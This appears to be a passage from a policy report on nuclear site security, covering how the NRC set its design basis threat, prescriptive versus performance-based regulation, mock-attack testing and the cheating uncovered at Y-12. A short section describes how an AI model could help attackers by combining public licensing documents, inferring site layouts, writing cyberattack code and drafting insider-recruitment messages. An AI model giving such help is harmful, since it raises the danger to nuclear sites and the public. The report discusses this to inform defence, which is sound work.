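The NRC revised its design basis threat for power plants in April 2003, adding attackers, weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined the process in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). NRC staff screened intelligence on terrorist attacks and sent a draft to the industry, other agencies and affected states in January 2003. They revised it as comments came in, and the commissioners, the political appointees who head the NRC, then voted on it.

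The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argued that such a large vehicle bomb was unlikely, that police would probably spot it, and that some sites lacked the land to keep vehicles far enough away. The staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed, reasoning that terrorists had rarely used larger ones.

The institute also objected to several weapons. One would have made the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete. Defending against another would have cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The staff removed some weapons from the list but kept one that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s, which the commissioners then removed.

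The commissioners removed two weapons that the staff wanted to include. The staff had reported that one had been found in weapons caches in the United States and that the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason in the document recording the decision, though individual commissioners gave theirs in their votes.

The threat still includes an active, violent insider, despite the industry's objections. The institute had estimated that defending against one would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for extra staff. The commissioners did let plants treat such an insider as less likely if they ran a programme of background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations.

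GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined", but criticised the use of the same staff to analyse the intelligence and handle the industry's objections, which made the threat appear to depend on what the industry thought it could afford. It also faulted the commissioners for having no explicit criteria for what a private force could reasonably be expected to defend against.

NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence, and GAO did not show otherwise. Discussing GAO's findings in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, of the non-profit Project On Government Oversight, made a stronger claim than GAO had, referring to the industry's "inappropriate influence".

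One comparison in GAO's report suggests that policy affected the NRC's design basis threat. The US Department of Energy, which has similar facilities to protect from sabotage, drew on similar intelligence for the number of attackers and the size of vehicle bombs, but its threat included a number of weapons that the NRC's left out. The two agencies may have read the evidence differently, but the NRC commissioners' explanations were partly about what private guards could handle, not just what terrorists might do.

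In a letter to GAO, the NRC (2006) said it had asked for comments during the analysis, rather than afterwards as usual, because it wanted to strengthen security quickly after the 2001 attacks. It said it had since returned to the normal order. It rejected any suggestion that its decisions were arbitrary and said that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement.

GAO later marked all its recommendations as implemented. This seems fair for the first complaint, because the NRC moved the job of collecting comments away from the threat analysts. It is more doubtful for the second. GAO had asked for criteria that set out specific factors and how the commissioners would weigh them, and it closed this item by citing the 2007 rule. But in that rule, the NRC said that detailed criteria would be "unduly restrictive". The NRC clarified who counts as an enemy of the state, but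 it did not explain how to decide what is reasonable for a private force.

Under a 1987 court ruling, the NRC may not consider economic factors in deciding what level of protection is adequate, and the NRC said it had not done so. It acknowledged that cost could matter in deciding how plants should meet the rule. Yet in 2003 the agency had asked the industry what each change would cost, and the commissioners had told the staff to study the cost of defending against one of the weapons they removed. One commissioner told GAO that he had supported including a weapon partly because defending against it was affordable.

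It seems hard to decide what is reasonable for a private company without considering cost. The IAEA's approach seems better here because cost is considered openly, as a separate adjustment after analysts have described the adversary. An official reviewing the file can then see how much of the reduction came from intelligence and how much from cost.

Other critics thought the number of attackers was too low, and some wanted plants to prepare for about nineteen, the number of hijackers in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC noted that one official report had counted those attacks as four separate hijackings. The NRC had based its own number on a statistical analysis of hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones. This method is reasonable for estimating a typical attack, but a nuclear plant might attract an unusual one. In May 2007, two campaign groups asked a federal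 appeals court to review the rule (Public Citizen, *Petition for Review*, 2007).

### Keeping the threat up to date

The IAEA suggests that a state might review its threat assessment and design basis threat every 12 to 18 months, though a review need not lead to a revision. Some events should prompt an earlier review, such as an attack anywhere that changes how serious the danger looks, a new type of facility, or a change in who is responsible for the response.

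Attackers may acquire a new ability between reviews, so the regulator should have a way to warn operators quickly, and operators should tell the regulator anything they hear informally. The state can also set threat levels in advance, each with a list of extra measures. When the level rises, the operator puts those measures in place immediately, without waiting for a new design basis threat.

American experience suggests that frequent reviews do not lead to frequent changes. Staff at the NRC report on the threat twice a year, but by 2006 the agency had revised the design basis threat for power plants only twice since the late 1970s. The first revision followed the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant site that same year. The second followed the attacks of 2001.

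Changes also take time to reach the sites. Plants had 18 months to implement the design basis threat of April 2003, and by November 2005 the NRC had run mock attacks at 20 of the 65 sites. The commissioners said they expected a period of "regulatory stability" while plants adjusted. This is reasonable because a plant cannot rebuild its defences every year, but it leaves the operator preparing for an old threat for a while.

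In June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its security requirements to focus on "credible risks". Chairman Ho Nieh said in the announcement (NRC, 2026) that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all of them for the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the only aim is to save owners money and that plants would become more vulnerable. Much of this disagreement is about which threats are credible.

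### Drones and AI

Drones test how well a design basis threat keeps up with new weapons. The IAEA's 2021 guide lists drones, missiles and directed energy weapons as means of attacking from a distance. In 2003 the NRC's staff advised against including infiltration by air, because terrorists had rarely used it against fixed sites. A method that relies on past attacks will tend to include a new weapon only after somebody has used it, which is why the IAEA wants states to consider credible abilities that attackers have not yet shown.

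Drones also make it harder to divide responsibility between operator and state. The NRC excluded aircraft because stopping them takes weapons that private guards may not have. If guards may not lawfully jam or shoot down a small drone, the same reasoning makes drones the government's responsibility. But a drone is far easier to get than an airliner, and it could cross the fence before anyone outside the site had time to respond.

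AI may change who can plan an attack. Lackner and Kara drew on meetings between nuclear security experts and AI developers in July and October 2025, where participants worried most about information that is already public, such as licence applications, environmental reviews and court documents. Most attackers cannot use this information because there is too much of it and it is too technical. An AI model could combine it, guess at blacked-out passages, infer a site's layout and look for gaps in the operator's safety analysis. It could also write code for a cyberattack or convincing messages to recruit an insider.

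The experts generally agreed that this would help most in choosing a weak target and planning the attack. Somebody would probably still have to get inside to finish an attack on the most dangerous sites. Some participants doubted how much of this was new, since older software could already sift large amounts of data.

If they are right about planning, AI raises only some entries on the IAEA's form. Attackers would have better planning skills, more knowledge of the site and better software, but the same numbers and weapons. This could change the results of two of the five tasks. A state may have screened out a group because it lacked the skill to attack a reactor, and would have to reconsider it. The state may also have assumed that only large, well-funded groups have expert knowledge and so ruled out a small group with that knowledge as unrealistic, but such a group is becoming more plausible.

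Reviews are also slow compared with AI development. A state that finished a review in July 2025, when the first of these meetings took place, would start its next one between July 2026 and January 2027. AI companies release new models several times in such a period. The IAEA's interim measures suit a sudden, specific danger, such as news that a group has obtained a particular weapon. They are less suited to a gradual improvement in every attacker's planning, because an operator cannot stay on high alert for years.

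The better tool is probably the policy adjustment in the third task, which lets a state assume attackers somewhat more capable than today's so that the protection still works as they improve. The IAEA suggests the same for new facilities, where stronger protection costs less to design in than to add later. Deciding how much more capable to assume requires estimating what AI models will be able to do over the next few years, and a nuclear regulator is unlikely to know this on its own. Lackner and Kara conclude that AI developers will have to be involved.

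## When do nuclear regulators prescribe measures, and when do they require results?

Once a state has decided which attackers to plan for, it can require specific measures, such as a second fence or an all-night guard, and send inspectors to check that they are in place. Or it can require a result, such as stopping the attackers in the design basis threat before they reach the plutonium, and let operators decide how to achieve it. In its 2018 guide, the IAEA calls the first approach prescriptive and the second performance-based. States can also combine them.

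### Who does which job

Both approaches start from the national threat assessment and involve much the same tasks. In its 2021 guide to threat assessment, the IAEA divides these tasks as follows.

| Job | Prescriptive approach | Performance-based approach |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the attackers | The regulator uses a representative threat statement | The regulator gives operators a design basis threat |
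| Working out how they might attack | The regulator does this for each category of material and type of facility | The operator does this for its own site, in cooperation with the regulator |
| Designing the protection | The regulator starts from the measures the IAEA recommends and adds more if those would not be enough | The operator designs a system to defeat the attacks and describes it in a security plan |
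| Making it binding | The regulator turns the measures into rules | The regulator evaluates the plan and, if it is good enough, approves it |
| Putting it into practice | The operator installs the measures that the rules require | The operator runs the facility under the approved plan |

The regulator develops a representative threat statement in nearly the same way as a design basis threat, but with less rigour and often with fewer organisations. Because the statement is not tailored to a particular site, the regulator can use it to write one set of rules for a whole class of sites, such as every research reactor with Category III fuel, and operators never need to see the statement itself.

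### What each approach demands

In the earlier invented example, an intruder needs 22 minutes to steal material from a vault, and guards need 17 minutes to assess the alarm and arrive, so the guards have 5 minutes to spare. The operator now wants to fit a cheaper door that takes 3 minutes to open instead of 10, and to station the guards closer so that they arrive in 5 minutes instead of 15. The intruder would then need 15 minutes and the guards 7, which leaves 8 to spare. A performance-based regulator could accept this change, but a rule requiring a 10-minute door would forbid it.

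A site could also meet the same rule and still fail. If the 10-minute door is in place but the guards are 25 minutes away, the intruder leaves 5 minutes before they arrive. The operator has broken no rule unless the regulator also set a response time. The IAEA notes that prescriptive requirements are better for checking individual measures than for showing that the whole system works. It doesn't rule out prescription for dangerous material, but it considers its recommendations on performance testing mostly relevant to the performance-based approach.

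A state that requires a result also has to define success. The IAEA lists three aims for the guards: keeping attackers away from the target, stopping them before they finish their task, or preventing them from taking material past a certain point, such as the site boundary. Guards who arrive after 17 minutes have 5 minutes to spare if they have to stop a thief from leaving, but only 1 minute if they have to keep the thief out of the vault. Stopping people at the boundary doesn't work against saboteurs, who don't need to take anything away.

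Prescription, though, is simple for both sides and easy to inspect. It also lets the state keep its threat assessment secret. Under a performance-based approach, the state has to share some of that assessment so that the operator knows what kind of attack to defend against, and the operator has to be able to protect what it is told. American operators may store sensitive security information only on computers that are not connected to a network, which the NRC considers a significant burden, particularly for companies designing new reactors. Prescription can still reveal part of the assessment, because a published wall thickness gives an attacker some idea of the explosives the regulator had in mind.

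The main drawback of the performance-based approach is the expertise it requires. The operator needs staff who can analyse attacks on its site, and the regulator needs staff who can judge designs that differ from one site to the next. The IAEA thinks prescription may be particularly appropriate where both the threat and the possible harm are low, or where a detailed threat assessment is not practicable. But if a state decides it needs the greater assurance of a design basis threat, the IAEA tells it to find the necessary money and skill. A shortage of experts is therefore a poor reason to rely on prescribed measures at a site with large amounts of plutonium.

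### Who answers for whether the protection is enough

Under paragraph 3.24 of the IAEA's 2018 guide, the state has the main responsibility for the risk when it prescribes measures, because it chose them. The operator is responsible only for operating and maintaining each measure so that it works, not for whether the measures are sufficient. For example, the operator is at fault if attackers get through because an alarm had been broken for a month, but the state is responsible if they get through a fence built to specification.

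Under a performance-based approach, the operator has to show that its system would defeat the attackers in the design basis threat, so the operator is responsible for making the system strong enough against threats up to that level. The state is still responsible for choosing the threat and approving the plan.

This division affects who has a reason to notice that protection has become inadequate. An operator under prescriptive rules gains little by pointing out that the required measures no longer work, since the fix would probably cost it money. The state has to notice for itself, which can take a long time. The NRC wrote its security rules for Category II material in 1979. After the attacks of 2001, studies identified vulnerabilities that the rules did not address, and the agency ordered extra measures at fuel facilities with Category I and III material. At the time, only research reactors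 and similar facilities held Category II material, so the NRC agreed on measures with them by letter and left the rules unchanged. It proposed new rules in 2026.

When an AI developer writes its own list of safeguards and follows it, no state has accepted responsibility for the list being good enough.

### How states combine the two

The IAEA describes two common ways to combine the approaches. In one, the state requires results for the material that could do the most harm, typically Category I, and prescribes measures for less dangerous material, such as Category III. This uses the expensive method where a mistake would be worst.

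The other is for the state to divide by subject, writing fixed rules for matters such as vetting staff and protecting sensitive information, and requiring results for everything else. The IAEA does not explain why it picks these subjects. One possible reason is that a mock attack can show whether guards arrive in time, whereas no comparable test can show that vetting has kept out every disloyal employee. A regulator that cannot measure a result may do better to require a known good practice, such as checking criminal records.

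The choice depends on the threat assessment as well as the category. The IAEA advises states to consider a design basis threat even for less dangerous sites if the assessment shows that somebody intends to attack, if it reveals a highly capable group whose intentions are unknown, or if the information is too poor to rely on. A state with poor information will struggle to write a good design basis threat, but the looser method would make the uncertainty worse, and the state can allow for gaps in its information when it makes the policy adjustment.

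A regulator that both prescribes measures and requires results can end up with the weaknesses of each approach. The IAEA expects a good combination to reduce those weaknesses, but this depends on how the state designs it.

### The American mixture

The NRC's rules for nuclear power plants, in Part 73 of its regulations, require a result and list many measures. A plant must protect against the design basis threat of sabotage by preventing significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The measures include at least ten armed responders, lighting of 0.2 foot-candles, clear areas called isolation zones, a review of the security programme every 24 months and 40 hours of on-the-job training.

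Some of these details are now outdated. The NRC argues that modern surveillance equipment can outperform a person looking across a yard lit to 0.2 foot-candles, and that better sensors often make the clear areas unnecessary. Operators of some spent fuel stores have had to request exemptions from rules written for reactors. The provisions for reactors using mixed oxide fuel have never applied to anyone.

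In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, including security rules that would "reduce unnecessary burdens". The NRC completed more performance-based rules for advanced reactors in March 2026. In June it proposed the broad revision, which would replace many of the prescriptive measures in Part 73 with performance criteria. Plants would still have to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise attackers, but they would decide how many armed responders they needed and how to light and search the site. Most of the old details would remain as voluntary guidance. The NRC would review a new applicant's plan before approving it, but would use inspections to check changes at existing plants. The comment period closed on 27 July 2026, and the NRC had apparently not issued a final rule by mid-November.

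The proposal would also change the result that plants have to achieve, from preventing core damage to preventing a release of radioactive material that exceeded certain dose limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that security forces would no longer have to stop attacks that caused a larger release than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC says the new wording suits reactors without a conventional core, and that existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent core damage. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a plant that failed to prevent core damage could apparently still comply if the doses stayed within the limits. The NRC's case for flexibility would be easier to judge if the agency had proposed the two changes separately, since a regulator can move from prescribing measures to requiring results without lowering the standard.

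Plants could also rely on the police or other armed responders from outside the site, but they would need the NRC's approval in advance to rely on them alone. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that police have competing duties, may arrive late and lack the training to fight modern terrorists. A reactor whose design would delay attackers for hours could wait for the police, but most current plants probably could not. The NRC expects the alternatives in its proposal to be available mostly to new types of reactor with security built into the design.

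A more serious problem is that the NRC wants to reduce testing at the same time. Once the fixed measures are gone, much of the evidence that a plant's own choices work will come from exercises. The NRC would cut the required tactical drills from four a year to two. Each member of a guard shift would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year, though each plant would still hold at least one a year. Separately, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the commissioners decided in April 2026 to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. Operators will then lead the exercises and the NRC will observe.

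The NRC's justification is that plants have mature training programmes and a good record. This argument is reasonable for an old plant that keeps its existing defences, weaker for one that uses the new flexibility to change them, and weaker still for a new reactor with no record. The NRC seems to recognise the problem with new reactors, since it asked the public whether the reductions should apply to new operators.

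Removing fixed measures also makes a plant's security depend more on the design basis threat. If the threat becomes less demanding, a plant that derives its number of armed responders from it can reduce that number, whereas a fixed minimum of ten would still apply. The industry has recommended revisions to the threat, and NRC security specialist Simonian (2026) recorded in *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* that NRC staff had met the trade association to clarify them.

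However, performance-based rules can be stricter than the rules they replace. For Category II material, the NRC's proposal would require operators to provide "prompt" instead of "early" detection, delay the theft of large amounts and analyse their sites' weaknesses. These changes would cover fuel enriched to just under 20%.

Lists of measures also tend to return as guidance. The NRC's rule on computer security at power plants already requires a result, but plants can choose from approved guidance documents that contain standard sets of controls. The NRC now proposes to cut about 19% of the controls in one of these documents. Operators that follow approved guidance have less to explain to the regulator, so most may take the same measures even under a flexible rule.

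### Claims, arguments and evidence in Britain

Britain relies more on required results. The *Security Assessment Principles* (2017) of its regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, set the outcomes that security should achieve and leave operators to show, through claims, arguments and evidence, how they will achieve them.

For example, an operator might claim that its guards would reach an intruder before the vault was open. Its argument would be that once a fence sensor detects the intruder, the barriers take 18 minutes to defeat, while the guards take 12 minutes to assess the alarm and arrive. The evidence might be timed attempts to break through the barriers, maintenance records for the sensor and the results of unannounced exercises. An inspector could accept the argument and still reject the claim, perhaps because every exercise took place in daylight.

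An American plant can partly satisfy an inspector by showing that it has ten armed responders, whereas a British operator would have to explain why its number is enough. The British approach makes it harder for an operator to comply without understanding its own defences, but it means more work for both the operator and the regulator. The regulator needs inspectors who can find the weak step in a well-written argument, since a company with good writers could otherwise make poor security look adequate.

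It is hard to tell which country's plants are better protected. RAND could not rank American regimes because there was too little public data, and the shortage would probably be worse in a comparison across countries.

### How detailed should Revision 6 be?

The IAEA's recommendations include both measures, such as a two-person rule, and required results, such as protection against a design basis threat. The measures are somewhat flexible, because the IAEA uses "should" to mean that states need to take the recommended measure or an equivalent alternative.

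The IAEA is drafting Revision 6 of INFCIRC/225 under a project plan dated December 2024. According to WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025), a nuclear transport industry body's summary of a meeting of the IAEA's guidance committee, INFCIRC/225 is one of four top-level security documents under revision at once. All four were at Step 5, the drafting stage, and the IAEA had scheduled a technical meeting for October 2025. A German website that tracks IAEA drafts still listed Revision 6 at Step 5 in February 2026. After the drafting stage, the committees have to review the draft, member states get 120 days to comment, and the committees review it again.

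In its February 2026 paper, NTI argues for a middle level of detail. A text that is too vague gives regulators and peer reviewers nothing to measure against, while one that is too prescriptive will hold back new technology and fit some countries badly. NTI therefore wants the text to define what good protection should achieve, assign responsibilities and name the essential programmes that every state should have. Technical methods would go into lower-level guides, which the IAEA can update faster. The slow pace of revision supports this approach. Revision 6 is planned for 2029, 18 years after Revision 5, and a device it recommended by name might be obsolete long before Revision 7.

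Many of NTI's proposals require neither a particular device nor a result. For instance, it wants states to have insider-threat programmes that are "systematic, documented, subject to regular reviews". An inspector can easily check that a programme exists, but a well-documented programme may still miss a disloyal employee. NTI also wants states to pass threat information to operators promptly. This suits a performance-based approach, but some states may have chosen prescription partly to avoid sharing that information.

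Countries new to nuclear power may need more detail than NTI's approach would give them. NTI expects that dozens could enter the field, some with inexperienced regulators. A design basis threat matters most at sites like nuclear power plants, yet these regulators are the least prepared to evaluate an operator's own design. They would probably have to begin by prescribing a list of measures and move towards requiring results as they gained experience. The lower-level guides could provide such a list, but they would then matter more than their place in the hierarchy suggests.

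The stronger objection to moving detail into lower-level guides, and the one that shaped Revision 5, is that supplier states need specific requirements to hold their customers to. Their agreements refer to INFCIRC/225, so a requirement that appears only in a lower-level guide may not bind anyone. This matters most for NTI's proposed minimum threat, which includes a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed and well-trained outsiders in more than one team, cooperation between the insider and the outsiders, and attacks using computers or drones. NTI wants this minimum in the lower-level guides, but it probably belongs in INFCIRC/225 itself. A duty to defeat the design basis threat means little if a state may choose an easy one, and setting a minimum would not restrict how an operator defends against it.

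## How is nuclear protection tested, and what have the tests found?

A regulator that requires an operator to defeat a specified attacker must check whether the operator could do it. Real attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to show this, so regulators and operators rely on tests, calculations and mock attacks. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, a technical guide from July 2025, describes these methods and how to combine them.

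More dangerous material requires more testing. Category I material requires a yearly test of the whole protection system, and the IAEA's 2018 guide suggests a force-on-force exercise, or mock attack, at least every two to three years. Each piece of security equipment must also be tested at least once a year, and some every month.

### From one sensor to a mock attack

These are the main methods, from the simplest to the most realistic.

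| Method | What the testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | Try to get past one sensor, break one barrier or time one group of guards | Gaps between components, such as an alarm that works but that nobody checks |
| Path analysis | List the routes an intruder could take and calculate the chance of catching the intruder in time on each | Tactics that do not follow a single route, such as a diversion |
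| Tabletop exercise | Move models of guards and attackers around a map or a scale model of the site | How people behave under pressure |
| Computer simulation | Let people or software control both sides in a model of the site, often many times over | Anything the model gets wrong |
| Force-on-force exercise | Send a mock adversary to attack the real site | Whatever the safety rules stop either side from doing |

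Each testing method provides input for the next. To find out how long a steel door would hold, experts attack a sample door several times, using only the tools attackers would have under the design basis threat, and record the average time. The operator keeps the result in a data library, along with the detection rates of its sensors and the response times of its guards. Path analysis combines these figures to find the weakest route into the site. The IAEA judges the design by that route, presumably because a competent attacker would look for it too. Planners then turn the weak routes into detailed attack plans, perhaps adding a second team or a disloyal employee, and choose a few to act out.

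Working in this order saves money. If simple arithmetic shows that the guards cannot arrive in time, a mock attack is unnecessary. Inspectors should also go through the checklist of required measures first and have the operator fix any problems, so that the site does not fail a mock attack because of a broken lock.

The drawback is that mistakes pass from one stage to the next. Attackers in an exercise don't blow up a real vault door, so a referee can make them wait for the time listed for that door in the data library. If the listed time is four minutes but the door would really fail in one, guards who win the exercise may still lose a real fight. A site therefore needs to test its doors even if it wins every mock attack.

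### How likely is the system to stop an attack?

The IAEA divides the guards' task into two parts. Interruption means reaching the attackers before they finish, and neutralisation means stopping them or making them give up. The standard measure of a protection system multiplies the two probabilities:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Analysts estimate the probability of neutralisation from simulations, exercises and expert judgement about each side's size, equipment and training. For the probability of interruption, they count only the sensors that trip early enough for the guards to arrive before the attackers finish.

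Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers must pass four layers of sensors, guards need 240 seconds to respond, and the guards would win the fight 80% of the time.

| Layer | Chance of detecting the attackers | Time the attackers still need | Enough time for the guards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 0.5 | 330 seconds | Yes |
| Building wall | 0.8 | 300 seconds | Yes |
| Inner area | 0.9 | 210 seconds | No |
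| Vault | 0.99 | 120 seconds | No |

Only the first two layers count. The chance that both miss the attackers is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability of interruption is 0.90. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an effectiveness of 0.72. An analyst who counted all four layers would get almost 0.80 and overestimate the site's protection.

Even a perfect vault sensor would leave the effectiveness at 0.72, because the guards would still arrive two minutes late. A vault that takes 60 seconds longer to open would help. The attackers would then need 270 seconds after reaching the inner area, so an alarm there would bring the guards in time. The chance that all three useful layers miss the attackers would fall to 0.01, and the effectiveness would rise to 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.79. Cutting the guards' response time to 200 seconds would have the same effect. Adding 60 seconds of delay between the fence and the building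 wall would not help, because it would only increase the fence's margin, which was already long enough.

Once effectiveness reaches 0.79, better sensors and barriers can add very little, because the guards still lose one fight in five. To improve further, the operator would have to spend on more guards, better weapons or training.

The calculation makes several simplifications:

- The layers fail independently. If attackers cut the power to the fence and wall sensors together, or an insider switched both off, the probability of interruption would fall to zero.
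- Every response takes exactly 240 seconds. If that is an average, the guards will sometimes take more than 300, and the wall sensor will then be useless.
- The guards' chance of winning does not depend on when they arrive. In practice, guards with an extra minute could take better positions.
- The attackers follow one route. Real ones might split up or stage a diversion.
- The attackers come from outside. An employee with a pass may not trip any of these sensors, and could steal a little material at a time.

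Analysts can deal with some of these problems by working through complete attack scenarios and estimating the chance of success directly, without multiplying two separate figures. The IAEA also recommends a separate analysis for insiders. But the simple formula is still useful for finding out which improvement to buy, since that was hard to tell from the four layers.

### Why the odds of an attack drop out

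Risk usually means the likelihood of an event combined with the harm it would do. For a nuclear site, this gives:

risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

The second term is 1 minus the effectiveness, or 0.28 in the example. The first term is hard to estimate because there have been too few attacks on nuclear sites to calculate a rate, and because attackers, unlike floods, can look for a weak site and wait for a good moment. The IAEA therefore says that, for planning, it may be enough to assume that an attack is certain. Specialists call the risk calculated this way conditional risk.

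In the example, a stronger vault cuts the conditional risk from 0.28 to about 0.21 times the harm, a reduction of about a quarter. This proportion doesn't depend on how often attacks happen, so an operator can compare the vault with another improvement of the same price without guessing the frequency.

An operator cannot use conditional risk to decide whether the vault is worth buying, because that depends on how likely an attack is. The measure also leaves out deterrence. Guards visible from the road may persuade a group to give up its plan, but the calculation begins after the group has decided to attack. Conditional risk is useful for comparing two sites only if attackers are about equally likely to choose either.

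The likelihood of an attack still affects how much protection a site gets, but earlier, when officials decide which attackers to include in the design basis threat. The operator must then treat those attackers as certain to come. This division of work seems sensible, because the intelligence services know more about who might attack and the operator knows more about its own site.

### Mock attacks on American power plants

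The United States publishes more about its mock attacks than most countries, although it keeps the details of each site's weaknesses secret. The first figures come from the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation, a programme of the 1990s. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of them (47%) the guards failed to stop the mock attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the NRC, adds that the owners had strengthened their security before the tests.

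The NRC ended the programme in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led it, filed a formal dissent, and other staff leaked their concerns to the press. The agency then reinstated the programme. The industry next proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. According to Lyman, the NRC was about to accept this when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular.

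The NRC suspended its exercises after those attacks and started a redesigned programme in November 2004. The following year Congress required an evaluation of each site at least once every three years, including force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable. The law also requires the NRC to deal with conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

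In the version the NRC ran until the end of 2025, an inspection took two weeks on site. In the first week, inspectors toured the plant, studied the guards' plans and played through attacks on a model of the site. They wrote scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers then had two weeks to plan and rehearse. Meanwhile, plant staff prepared instructions for the referees and could object to anything they thought unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. In the second on-site week, the attackers tried to reach and "destroy" a target set, a combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. Both sides fired blanks and lasers, and a second guard force stayed on duty in case of a real attack.

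The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the latest results, for 2025. The agency inspected 17 power plants and one fuel facility with Category I material, and completed 33 exercises. It rated 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal. A marginal rating means that the attackers destroyed part of the target set but the guards saved the rest. Three more exercises did not take place, two because of bad weather and one because the government had run out of approved funding.

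Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year. If 2025 was a typical year and each failure came from a different inspection, guards lost at about one inspection in 18, compared with almost one in two in the 1990s. Lyman puts the current failure rate at 5% to 10% of plants a year and agrees that security has improved significantly. The improvement came even though the NRC made the assumed attackers stronger after 2001, but the 1990s and current programmes differ too much for an exact comparison.

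All eight of the remaining failures led to a "green" finding, the lowest grade, which the NRC gives to problems of very low security significance. A member of Congress who read only the grades would not guess that the mock attackers had won. The grade may still be a reasonable guide to how much extra scrutiny a plant needs, because a green finding needs no further action from the regulator once the plant has corrected the problem.

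Of the 61 problems that inspectors found at power plants in 2025, 41 concerned computer security and only five came from force-on-force inspections, which use mock attacks. The NRC expects the number to fall as the plants' computer security programmes mature. Inspections of these programmes began only in 2022. But computer security is the part of nuclear protection that most resembles guarding an AI model's weights, and the armed guards' impressive record is little evidence of how well it works.

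### What went wrong at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy. On 26 June 2003, its guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General investigated a performance test of a guard force and published its findings in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). The day before the test, two of the guards who were to take part had watched simulations of all four attacks. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others. The investigators also watched the simulations and found that certain events would have let a guard identify which attack was under way. They concluded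 that nobody should rely on the results.

The investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose and whether there would be a diversion. They also said managers had swapped in their best guards or kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby, and that someone would follow the mock attackers as they toured the site beforehand. According to them, some guards had disabled the laser gear that registers hits by putting the batteries in backwards or smearing mud or Vaseline over the sensors.

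The DOE Office of Inspector General found these accounts credible but had no documents to support them. Two employees of Wackenhut, the security contractor, denied leaking anything. They said the company trained its guards on the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted, so a guard might mistake ordinary training for a leak. This could explain some of the accounts, but not the use of Vaseline.

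Wackenhut had a financial interest in the results because its fee depended partly on its performance. The department had paid it $2.2 million in award fees and rated its work "outstanding" for the period through July 2003, according to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*. The company had also helped plan the tests that its guards took. The investigators asked the department to reconsider this arrangement and to consider their findings when it set the fee.

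The compromise came to light only because the simulations and the exercise gave different results. This is a good reason to use several methods, even when one is much more realistic than the others. If the managers at Y-12 had assumed the live exercise must be right, they would probably have concluded that the computer model was too pessimistic and might have adjusted it.

Y-12's next public failure came on 28 July 2012, when three peace activists got into the site and reached the building that stores bomb-grade uranium. They spray-painted slogans on the building and splashed it with human blood (Huotari, 2012, *Y-12 camera didn't work, hammering trespassers mistaken for maintenance*). A security camera was broken, and guards mistook the activists' hammering for maintenance work.

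The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) described "multiple system failures" at the Y-12 nuclear facility, including "troubling displays of ineptitude" in responding to alarms. The site had also failed to maintain critical equipment and relied too much on stopgaps. Before the break-in, the contractor's assessments had concluded that security was good, according to Security Magazine's *Audit Finds Multiple Security Lapses at Y-12 Nuclear Facility*.

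The IAEA's formula for the probability of detection helps to explain how this could happen. It multiplies the chance that a sensor trips by the chance that somebody assesses the alarm correctly. If a hypothetical sensor trips for 95% of intruders but staff assess only 20% of its alarms correctly, the site detects 19% of intruders.

The activists had none of the weapons or training that a design basis threat includes. The IAEA suggests that planners consider a very demanding scenario for a mock attack, on the reasoning that a site that can cope with it can cope with easier attacks. This is sensible when the danger is that the guards will be outnumbered or outgunned, but Y-12 failed because of inattention and poor maintenance, and a more formidable attack would not have tested for those. Guards in an exercise know that an attack is coming, so they are unlikely to mistake the attackers for a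 repair crew. An unannounced check of how the alarm station handled a single alarm would have cost less and probably revealed more.

A few weeks later the department sent inspectors to examine the site's guards. Late in the evening of 29 August 2012, an inspector found a copy of the next day's knowledge test in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how it got there. Department officials had sent the test to the company that ran Y-12 so that it could check the test's accuracy, because government staff at many sites knew too little about the guards' work. The company passed it to the guard contractor, whose officers circulated it, with the answers, as a training aid. They said they had not meant to cheat. The investigators doubted this because the document was clearly marked as a test, but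 they had no direct evidence to the contrary.

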